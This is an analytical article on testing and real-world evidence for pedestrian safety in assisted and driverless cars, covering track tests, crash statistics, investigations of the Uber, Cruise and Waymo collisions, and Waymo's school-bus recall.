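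The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the physical track. A learned policy, version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, drove the car. A child-sized dummy on a robotic platform crossed the road away from any crosswalk while the car drove at 20 mph (32 km/h). In high-risk cases at that speed, a car that has to stop completely has 6 to 11 metres to do so, even if it reacts instantly. The Tesla avoided the dummy in all five cases, which included at least one at each risk level. It also passed five cases in which a dummy car turned left in front of it.

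Five cases without a failure leave the same 45% upper limit on the failure rate as the Camry's five runs. If the team ran each case three times, as in simulation, and the repeats were independent, the limit would fall to 18%. Liu and colleagues fairly describe the trial as a demonstration that their method works on a real car. It shows that this version could stop for a child who stepped out late, at least by day and on this track, but not how often it would fail to do so.

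### Why the benefit is smaller on the road

Millions of cars now have pedestrian emergency braking, so researchers can check its effect in crash records. They do not know how far each car has driven near pedestrians, so they compare pedestrian crashes with crashes that the braking should not affect. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) used Swedish records and chose crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as the comparison. They counted 438 pedestrians hit by cars with the system and 1,361 such cars struck from behind. For cars without it, the numbers were 1,690 and 4,206.

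(438 ÷ 1,361) ÷ (1,690 ÷ 4,206) = 0.80

Cars with the system therefore hit about 20% fewer pedestrians than expected, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If automatic braking makes a car more likely to be struck from behind, the true benefit is smaller. In darkness, the estimated reduction was 17%, with a margin of 18 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, found in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) that pedestrian automatic braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.6% to 13.2%, even though the analysis included more than 17,000 such crashes. By comparison, automatic braking for other vehicles cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%. Earlier IIHS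 research found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but a negligible effect on dark roads.

All of these figures are far below AAA's 90%, the share of daytime runs in which its cars avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing. They also fall short of an earlier prediction, cited by Amin and colleagues, that the technology would cut pedestrians' risk of death by 84% to 87%, though the size of that gap is uncertain because the prediction was for deaths rather than collisions. Track results also start from a different baseline. In AAA's test the driver never brakes, but on the road drivers avoid most easy collisions themselves, so the collisions left for the system to prevent are harder.

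Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues argue in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (2026 Enhanced Safety of Vehicles conference) that track tests are too simple. In German and Swedish crash records, they found that the standard scenario, in which a car goes straight and a pedestrian crosses its path, accounts for 52% to 69% of collisions with pedestrians. The rest include collisions with turning and reversing cars.

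Even straight crossings rarely look like the test. Of 140 studied in detail, 124 had posts, fences, bins or similar clutter, and in 67 something had blocked the view, most often another vehicle. Pedestrians in reconstructed German crashes averaged 7 km/h, compared with 5 km/h for AAA's dummy. Many people at a crossing in Norway cut across at an angle, and pedestrians in Stockholm sped up just before stepping into the road.

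The evidence on blocked views is more convincing than the evidence on clutter, such as posts. A car has less time to react to somebody who steps out from behind a van, whatever sensors it has. But posts line most city streets, so they would appear in most crash photographs even if they had no effect on detection. To show that posts affect detection, researchers would have to compare these crashes with encounters in which the car braked successfully, or add posts to a track test and change nothing else.

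A rough calculation suggests that the narrowness of the tests could explain much of the gap. In the German data, about 52% of collisions are straight crossings and 55% of those have no obstruction, so unobstructed straight crossings make up about 29% of collisions. In AAA's tests with dummies in ordinary clothing, cars avoided 60% of collisions at night and 90% by day. If cars avoided unobstructed straight-crossing collisions at those rates, and no others, total collisions would fall by 17% to 26%, which is close to the Swedish and IIHS estimates. The lower PARTS figure may partly reflect older cars, since it covers models from 2015 to 2023 and AAA's 2019 cars never braked at night. But PARTS found no significant improvement in newer models, so age may not be the whole explanation.

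Amin and colleagues suggest that makers may also have set the systems to brake too rarely, to avoid false alarms. They found that pedestrians hit by cars with the system were as badly hurt as those hit by cars without it, and about 12% of cases in both groups involved serious injuries. They think the system may either prevent a collision or do nothing. But the Malibu's slower impacts show that the system can slow a car without preventing the collision. The injury figures could also match if braking prevented the mildest collisions and made some serious ones mild.

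### Tuning to a known test

Carmakers know in advance how the main safety ratings work, and good ratings help sell cars. According to IIHS, makers are improving night-time braking in response to ratings that now emphasise it. Ratings are meant to have this effect, but a maker can also improve its score by tuning the system closely to the test's speed, dummy and clothing. Perez warns in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that a system which does well in favourable conditions may do worse on the road.

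The Honda CR-V's results show that a rating may be a poor guide to performance in slightly different conditions. The car had earned the second-highest grade in the IIHS night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, but in the clothing study it hit the dummy in 84% of runs. This doesn't prove that Honda tuned the car to the test, because a detector can be fragile without anyone intending it. The cause matters to the tester, because publishing less about the test would discourage tuning but wouldn't improve a detector that is fragile for other reasons.

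Tests can also give high scores to cars that brake unnecessarily. AAA's dummy crossed the car's path in every run, so a car that braked for every moving shape would have had a perfect score. On the road, it would brake for people waiting at the kerb, so drivers might turn the system off. Petersson and colleagues therefore want testers to consider unnecessary braking when they add more realistic scenes.

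Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, began varying the conditions in its tests in 2026. Palao, Schram and colleagues describe the aim in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* as rewarding systems that work consistently in realistic conditions. Under Euro NCAP's *Verification Conditions for Robustness Layers* (2025), laboratories check whether a car performs as its maker claims when the speed or starting position changes, or when there is clutter, glare or an obstruction. For now, each test changes only one condition, so it would miss a fault that appears only when two conditions change together, such as reflective clothing and glare.

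Fixed tests allow fair comparison. AAA could attribute the rise from 0% to 60% to the cars because it kept the same speed, lighting and crossing as in 2019. It also repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 centimetres from its path. If one car had faced a slow walker in the open and another a runner behind a van, their scores would have depended more on the crossings than on the cars.

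This argument is strongest when the sample is small. With five runs per car, random variation could easily give one car three hard crossings and another none. Such differences average out over thousands of simulated laps, so Liu and colleagues can randomise the traffic in their simulator, which makes the test harder to game. A physical tester could get some of the same benefit by choosing new conditions each year, keeping them secret until the test and putting every car through the same set. The tester would still need to keep a few runs the same every year to compare one year's cars with the next.

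## Three collisions between automated cars and pedestrians

Public documents on three US collisions, in Tempe in 2018, San Francisco in 2023 and Santa Monica in 2026, give enough detail to examine whether a small test could have exposed the causes beforehand. Track testers have to guess which speeds, clothes and movements will cause trouble, whereas investigators of a collision know the outcome and can look for its causes in the car's logs.

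### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit, with a supervisor in the driver's seat. The table summarises the car's log from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

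| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
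| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected her about 107 metres away, so their range was sufficient. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions. Like the Rochester car, which used single images, it then could not calculate her speed, so it usually treated her as a new, stationary object.

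The system also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never gave that label to the woman who was hit. The NTSB is inconsistent about the reason: in one passage it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it describes labelling and assigning goals as separate steps, which fits the rest of its account better.

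The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. The object classifier was probably learned, but the investigators describe how the system discarded positions, chose goals and handled emergencies as part of its design. A better classifier would have made the fault rarer but would not have removed it.

### A second without braking

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that it could check for a false alarm or the supervisor could take over, but it did not alert the supervisor when the delay began. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the delay. The system then sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because the designers had ruled out hard braking when it would reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

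Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Braking at once within these limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The Volvo's brakes were stronger than the system's limit, and in theory full braking from the first instant would have stopped the car in 21 of the remaining 22 metres. But real brakes take time to build up force, so the car needed to predict her path earlier.

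Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system drove, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. In the simulations, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 cases and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the encounter on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before impact.

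### The supervisor

The supervisor was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. During the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of that point. This limit seems too strict. The investigators apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left at full speed, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop, so an attentive driver would have had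 roughly 2.6 seconds to react. The extra time strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive supervisor could probably have prevented the death.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing causes. It also cites research showing that people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars.

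A short pedestrian test is unlikely to expose this kind of inattention, because a supervisor who expects twenty encounters in an afternoon has a reason to watch each one, unlike someone on a seventy-fourth lap at night. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. As in the Rochester tests, takeovers may have hidden some of the software's failures.

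Checking on the supervisors would have been much cheaper than driving more miles. Uber had cameras facing them but seldom reviewed the video. If someone looks down 34% of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five randomly chosen frames will show it. A single downward glance could be innocent, but repeated glances would have justified watching the rest of the recording.

### San Francisco: a second movement after the collision

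Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, released two reports it had commissioned on a collision in San Francisco. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal. She passed in front of a driverless Cruise car that had just set off from a traffic light, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

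The Cruise car had tracked her as she crossed. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because a learned component predicted she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk may have broken California's traffic rules. The software compared the car's planned path with the paths of the woman and the Nissan, but did not consider that the Nissan might hit her.

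The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 6.55 metres away. Exponent calculates that the car would just have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It began to brake about half a second later, after travelling 4.4 of those metres, and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

Exponent's own figures contradict its conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan striking the pedestrian. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the second collision, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point of impact. Exponent's comparison with human drivers also favours the car too much, because it overstates the time a driver needed. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to react and another 1.1 to 1.2 to stop, but a car braking for that long covers only the distance it would travel in about 0.6 seconds at full speed.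 A driver who reacted to the first collision within about 2.3 seconds could therefore have stopped in time, though a slower driver could not have.

The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with the woman underneath. It moved off again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent traces this movement to two errors:

1. The collision-detection software used an inaccurate estimate of her position and concluded that something had struck the car's side. This called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop on the spot.
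2. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on to find an acceptable place.

The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car finally stopped because the software treated a slipping wheel as a fault. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

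As in Tempe, the system had classified her only intermittently before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what happened afterwards. After a collision, the software treated all objects other than vehicles as pedestrians. Better classification would therefore not have stopped the dragging unless the system had also estimated her position more accurately. The published analysis omits many technical details, so it does not establish whether any part of the collision detection was learned.

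California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the collision. Cruise recalled the software in November. Its recall notice describes the risk as an unwanted attempt to pull over after hitting someone low on the ground.

### Santa Monica: a child between stopped cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, describes five cars waiting in line at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, which had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, hit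 her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives a contact speed of under 6 mph and states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second each second, the car reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than the modelled human. A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14 mph, so the benefit could be considerable. But the comparison appears to assume the human started at the same speed, and a careful driver might have passed the line of cars more slowly.

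Judging by Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian if it had begun braking at the same place from 15 mph instead of 17. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A 15-mph school zone had ended about 12 metres before the point of impact, so the car was not breaking the limit there.

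The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency is examining whether the car was careful enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it responded properly after the impact. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB says it was in the waiting line.

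By early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have published a final conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a separate NHTSA recall query about Waymo cars and school buses. The agencies' documents and Waymo's statement do not identify which parts of the driving system were learned.

Unlike the Cruise car, this car stopped almost immediately after the impact and stayed where it was while a remote worker called the emergency services. The worker later directed it to the kerb.

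### Faults that a small test could expose

Some of these faults were in the software's logic and could have appeared at any speed. Others depended on the car's stopping distance or on what its sensors could detect from their positions.

| Fault | Depends on speed or view? | Smallest test likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: position history lost when the label changed | No | Replay recorded data and force the label to change |
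| Uber: no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | No | Stage one such crossing and log the predicted path |
| Uber: brakes held back for a second | Partly | Move a dummy into a slow vehicle's path at very short range |
| Cruise: no prediction that two other road users might collide | No | Simulate the two on crossing paths |
| Cruise: braking half a second late | Yes | Full-size car at road speed |
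| Cruise: pulling over with a person underneath | Partly | Roll a full-size car slowly into a dummy on the ground |
| Waymo: possibly too fast past stopped cars | Yes | Log its speed past a queue, then add a child dummy |

A walking-speed test would expose Uber's prediction fault only if the tester checked for more than collisions. With 1.2 seconds' warning, a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second is 1.8 metres from the person and can stop in about half a metre, so it would pass the test even if it had predicted that the person was standing still. The label might also change less at close range, where lidar returns more points from a person and a bicycle. Forcing the label to change in a replay avoids both problems and doesn't need a vehicle.

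The same test could miss the braking delay. A vehicle with Uber's limits could stop smoothly from walking pace in about 0.8 metres, so the delay would begin only if someone appeared closer than that. The vehicle would then travel up to 1.5 metres and hit them. A tester could run thousands of trials without triggering the delay if every pedestrian stepped out two metres ahead.

Reproducing the Cruise fault requires a full-size car, because the car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper and a model car would not recreate that. It doesn't require road speed, so a tester could use a soft dummy and check that the car stayed still after touching it. In some lanes, a car with a correct map might already be in an acceptable place to stop and could pass by luck. In an inner lane, a car that mistook the contact for a side collision would probably drive towards the edge of the road.

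The dummy's position matters too. Exponent says the woman landed face down on the road, while a remote worker who watched the video saw her flung onto the car's bonnet. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. A few trials with the dummy in different positions (upright, lying down, and partly under the bumper) would be more useful than many trials with it in the same position.

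Slow tests can show little about Cruise's late braking or Waymo's speed. A half-second delay in braking adds less than a metre of travel at walking pace, but more than four metres at the Cruise car's speed. The track tests with dummies described earlier can provide the realistic speeds and sight lines needed to study these cases.

### Would anyone have thought of these tests beforehand?

Once investigators have explained a collision, it is easy to design a test that would have revealed the problem, but beforehand that test was one of thousands, most of which would have revealed nothing. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was extraordinary, and by Cruise's count it caused the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

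But a tester didn't have to foresee the Nissan to test for this danger, because the dragging required only that a person end up under or close to the car after a collision. Federal guidance in 2017 had already listed behaviour after a crash among 12 safety topics for developers to address. Cruise's software also included several responses to collisions, so its engineers had expected some. The long record without an injury made staged tests more important, because there had been little chance to see what the software would do after an injury.

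Uber had even clearer warnings. Its supervisors reported meeting pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, "routinely" in one part of the NTSB's account and "occasionally" in another. Their training included practising such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies, so the company had the equipment to test its software in the same way. Uber also knew that some supervisors broke its phone policy. It caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine.

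The hindsight objection is stronger for the details of the collision. If Uber had staged an ordinary jaywalker, its system might have passed the test by labelling the person correctly throughout and predicting the crossing from their speed. The tester would have needed to think of someone pushing a bicycle, or at least to vary what pedestrians carried and pushed. Uber later reran the collision with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the new version could handle this encounter, but Uber already knew what the software had to recognise, so the result is weak evidence about how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

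Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, so it could have staged a broad set of hazards. At the pace of the earlier track experiment, eight people could set up 200 hazards and run each five times in about 120 working days. Five runs would probably be enough to find faults that occur most of the time in a particular situation.

Developers can also test general rules without predicting the exact scene of a collision. They could check in every replay that relabeling an object never erases its speed, and after every simulated impact that the car stays still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. But a car that waits after every minor bump may block traffic or an ambulance. Pulling over, as Cruise had programmed its cars to do, helps avoid this, so a developer who forbids it needs to test what happens around a car that stays put.

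## Injury rates from robotaxi fleets

Measuring how often collisions happen requires counting them over a known distance of ordinary driving. Investigators can explain a single collision, but that doesn't tell them how often similar ones will happen. Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough for researchers to measure the rate of pedestrian injuries, but not pedestrian deaths.

### Miles without a death

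In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They took the human rate from 2013, when 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of encounters. For a death rate of r per mile and 95% confidence, the number of miles needed is

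n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. In the figures it uses, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes adds about 9% to the distance.

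Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better fleet about 44. Chance alone makes a count of 44 vary by about 6.6 (its square root), and the gap of 11 is 1.65 times that, just enough for 95% confidence. The paper criticises RAND and two companies for assuming that counts follow a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The assumption is reasonable for 44 deaths but not for one or two.

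These figures cover all road deaths. NHTSA counted 7,314 pedestrian deaths in 2023, when Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is one pedestrian death every 438 million miles, so the distance needed for pedestrians is three times that, about 1.3 billion miles. Using 7,000 deaths and the 3.3 trillion miles driven in 2024 would give a similar distance, 1.4 billion miles.

Driving 1.3 billion miles is enough to show that a fleet causes fewer pedestrian deaths than human drivers only if no pedestrian dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 2.1 billion miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of causing no pedestrian deaths over 1.3 billion miles, and one that caused 80% fewer deaths would still have nearly a 50% chance of causing at least one.

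### Seven pedestrian injury crashes

Injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause three injuries in about 4 million miles.

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Regardless of fault, they had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, about one every 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 93 such crashes.

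| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash with a pedestrian injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events, to Waymo's totals. They treat the human rate as known, which is reasonable as far as random error is concerned because that rate is based on billions of miles. The pedestrian interval starts at 84% because a fleet that averaged 14 such crashes over this distance could still have had only seven by luck.

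Kusano and colleagues (2025) found a similar reduction of 92% in a peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles, which Waymo summarises. The newer total includes those miles, so the two results are not independent. Most of the paper's authors work for Waymo.

### Matching the human benchmark

The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends as much on the estimated rate for human drivers as on the robotaxis' own rate. Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. But the estimated rate for human drivers is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco.

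Waymo estimates human crash rates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If 40% of all traffic is downtown, the county average is 3.6. A robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would have on that mix of streets.

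Adjusting the human crash rate for the streets a fleet drives on can change it substantially. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites a San Francisco analysis of a fleet that first tested in areas with fewer crashes than average. Once the fleet began commercial service, the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30% above the county average. An unadjusted comparison would have made the cars look too safe relative to human drivers during testing and not safe enough afterwards.

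The second adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, whereas robotaxi companies must report any crash in which somebody alleges an injury. Dividing the number in police records by 0.68 therefore gives an estimate of the total. Without this step, the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would fall to about 63, and the reduction would be 89% instead of 93%.

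The national figure may be wrong for particular cities or for pedestrians, as Waymo partly acknowledges. But the estimate of 93 would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include no improvement, which is hard to believe. The finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than the average driver is therefore fairly secure, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

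Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles. This makes the comparison fair, but neither total would include a pedestrian who fell while jumping out of the way.

### What critics dispute

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American pressure group, objects that Waymo's total mileage is tiny, at about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today. The objection is weak for injuries but much stronger for deaths. The precision of the injury comparison depends on the number of events, not on the share of national driving, and seven crashes against an expected 93 is a large difference.

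Critics have also pointed out that the cars sometimes travel empty. This may lower the total number of injuries, since there are no occupants to hurt, but it can hardly affect the number of pedestrians injured.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The results may therefore not carry over to unmapped towns or country roads. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hours its cars drive because the traffic data are annual averages. The human rate used for comparison is too low if the cars drive unusually often at night, which understates Waymo's advantage, and too high if they drive mostly by day, which overstates it.

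The right benchmark also depends on the question. An average of all drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. That average suits a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm overall, because those drivers are on its streets. A sober, attentive driver is a better benchmark for judging whether a car drives as carefully as it should around a school, but nobody has reliable mileage figures for such drivers. Waymo makes that comparison in simulation, as it did for the Santa Monica collision.

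Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage, so other researchers can check its calculations. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Scanlon and colleagues knew of no other company that had released enough data for such a check by December 2025.

### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo's data cannot yet show whether its cars kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would kill an average of 0.62 pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, so cars that were only as safe as human drivers would still have a 54% chance of killing none over that distance.

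National figures may be too low a benchmark for dense cities. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were twice the national rate, the required distance would halve to about 650 million miles. Even then, human drivers would have a 29% chance of a clean record over the distance covered so far.

Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. With the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles that Scanlon and colleagues give, Kalra and Paddock's distance for deaths of all kinds falls from 275 million miles to 250 million. Waymo appears to have driven that far, but the distance also has to be free of deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so any of its three crashes in that category could have been fatal.

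The injury record is still only indirect evidence about pedestrian deaths. A car that hits fewer pedestrians will probably kill fewer, unless the collisions it fails to avoid are unusually severe, and seven crashes are too few to rule that out.

Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars covered about 50 million in the following quarter. At that pace they would reach a total of 1.3 billion in about five years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

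### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The cars usually slowed or stopped, but then moved off too soon.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software contained a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The rule caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear its path. Waymo doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned.

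A staged test with a real school bus might have found this fault, but only if the tester kept watching after the car stopped. A trial that ended at the stop would have been recorded as a success. If the fault appeared in one encounter in ten, twenty longer trials would probably have exposed it. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has published how many school buses the cars met.

Waymo installed a software correction for illegal school bus passing in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and in December it issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district, in a letter that NHTSA published, listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district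 on 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have received the correction. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its changes sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The passes continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine, Education Week (2026) reported. Austin had four more over roughly nine weeks, including the Christmas holidays, which suggests that the correction made the problem less frequent but did not end it.

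At least one later pass had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A track test of the car alone could not have exposed the worker's mistake.

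On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to decide whether the correction was adequate. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. This doesn't establish that the correction failed, because the fault was widespread for about two months before the correction, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot compare the actual rates.

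Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the pass and issue a ticket, and the period includes the summer holidays. NHTSA had announced no conclusion by early December 2026.

### A low average and a repeatable fault

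When Waymo announced the recall, it also pointed out that its cars have twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Both statements can be true, because a fleet's injury rate adds up many situations, each weighted by how often it occurs:

injury rate = Σ (encounters of each kind per mile × chance of injury in each)

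Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, drives past it one time in 20, and hits a child in one of every 1,000 passes. It would then injure one child every 200 million miles. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the cars would pass stopped school buses more than 1,300 times, but the fault would add only one or two crashes to the existing seven, and the reduction would fall from 93% to about 91%.

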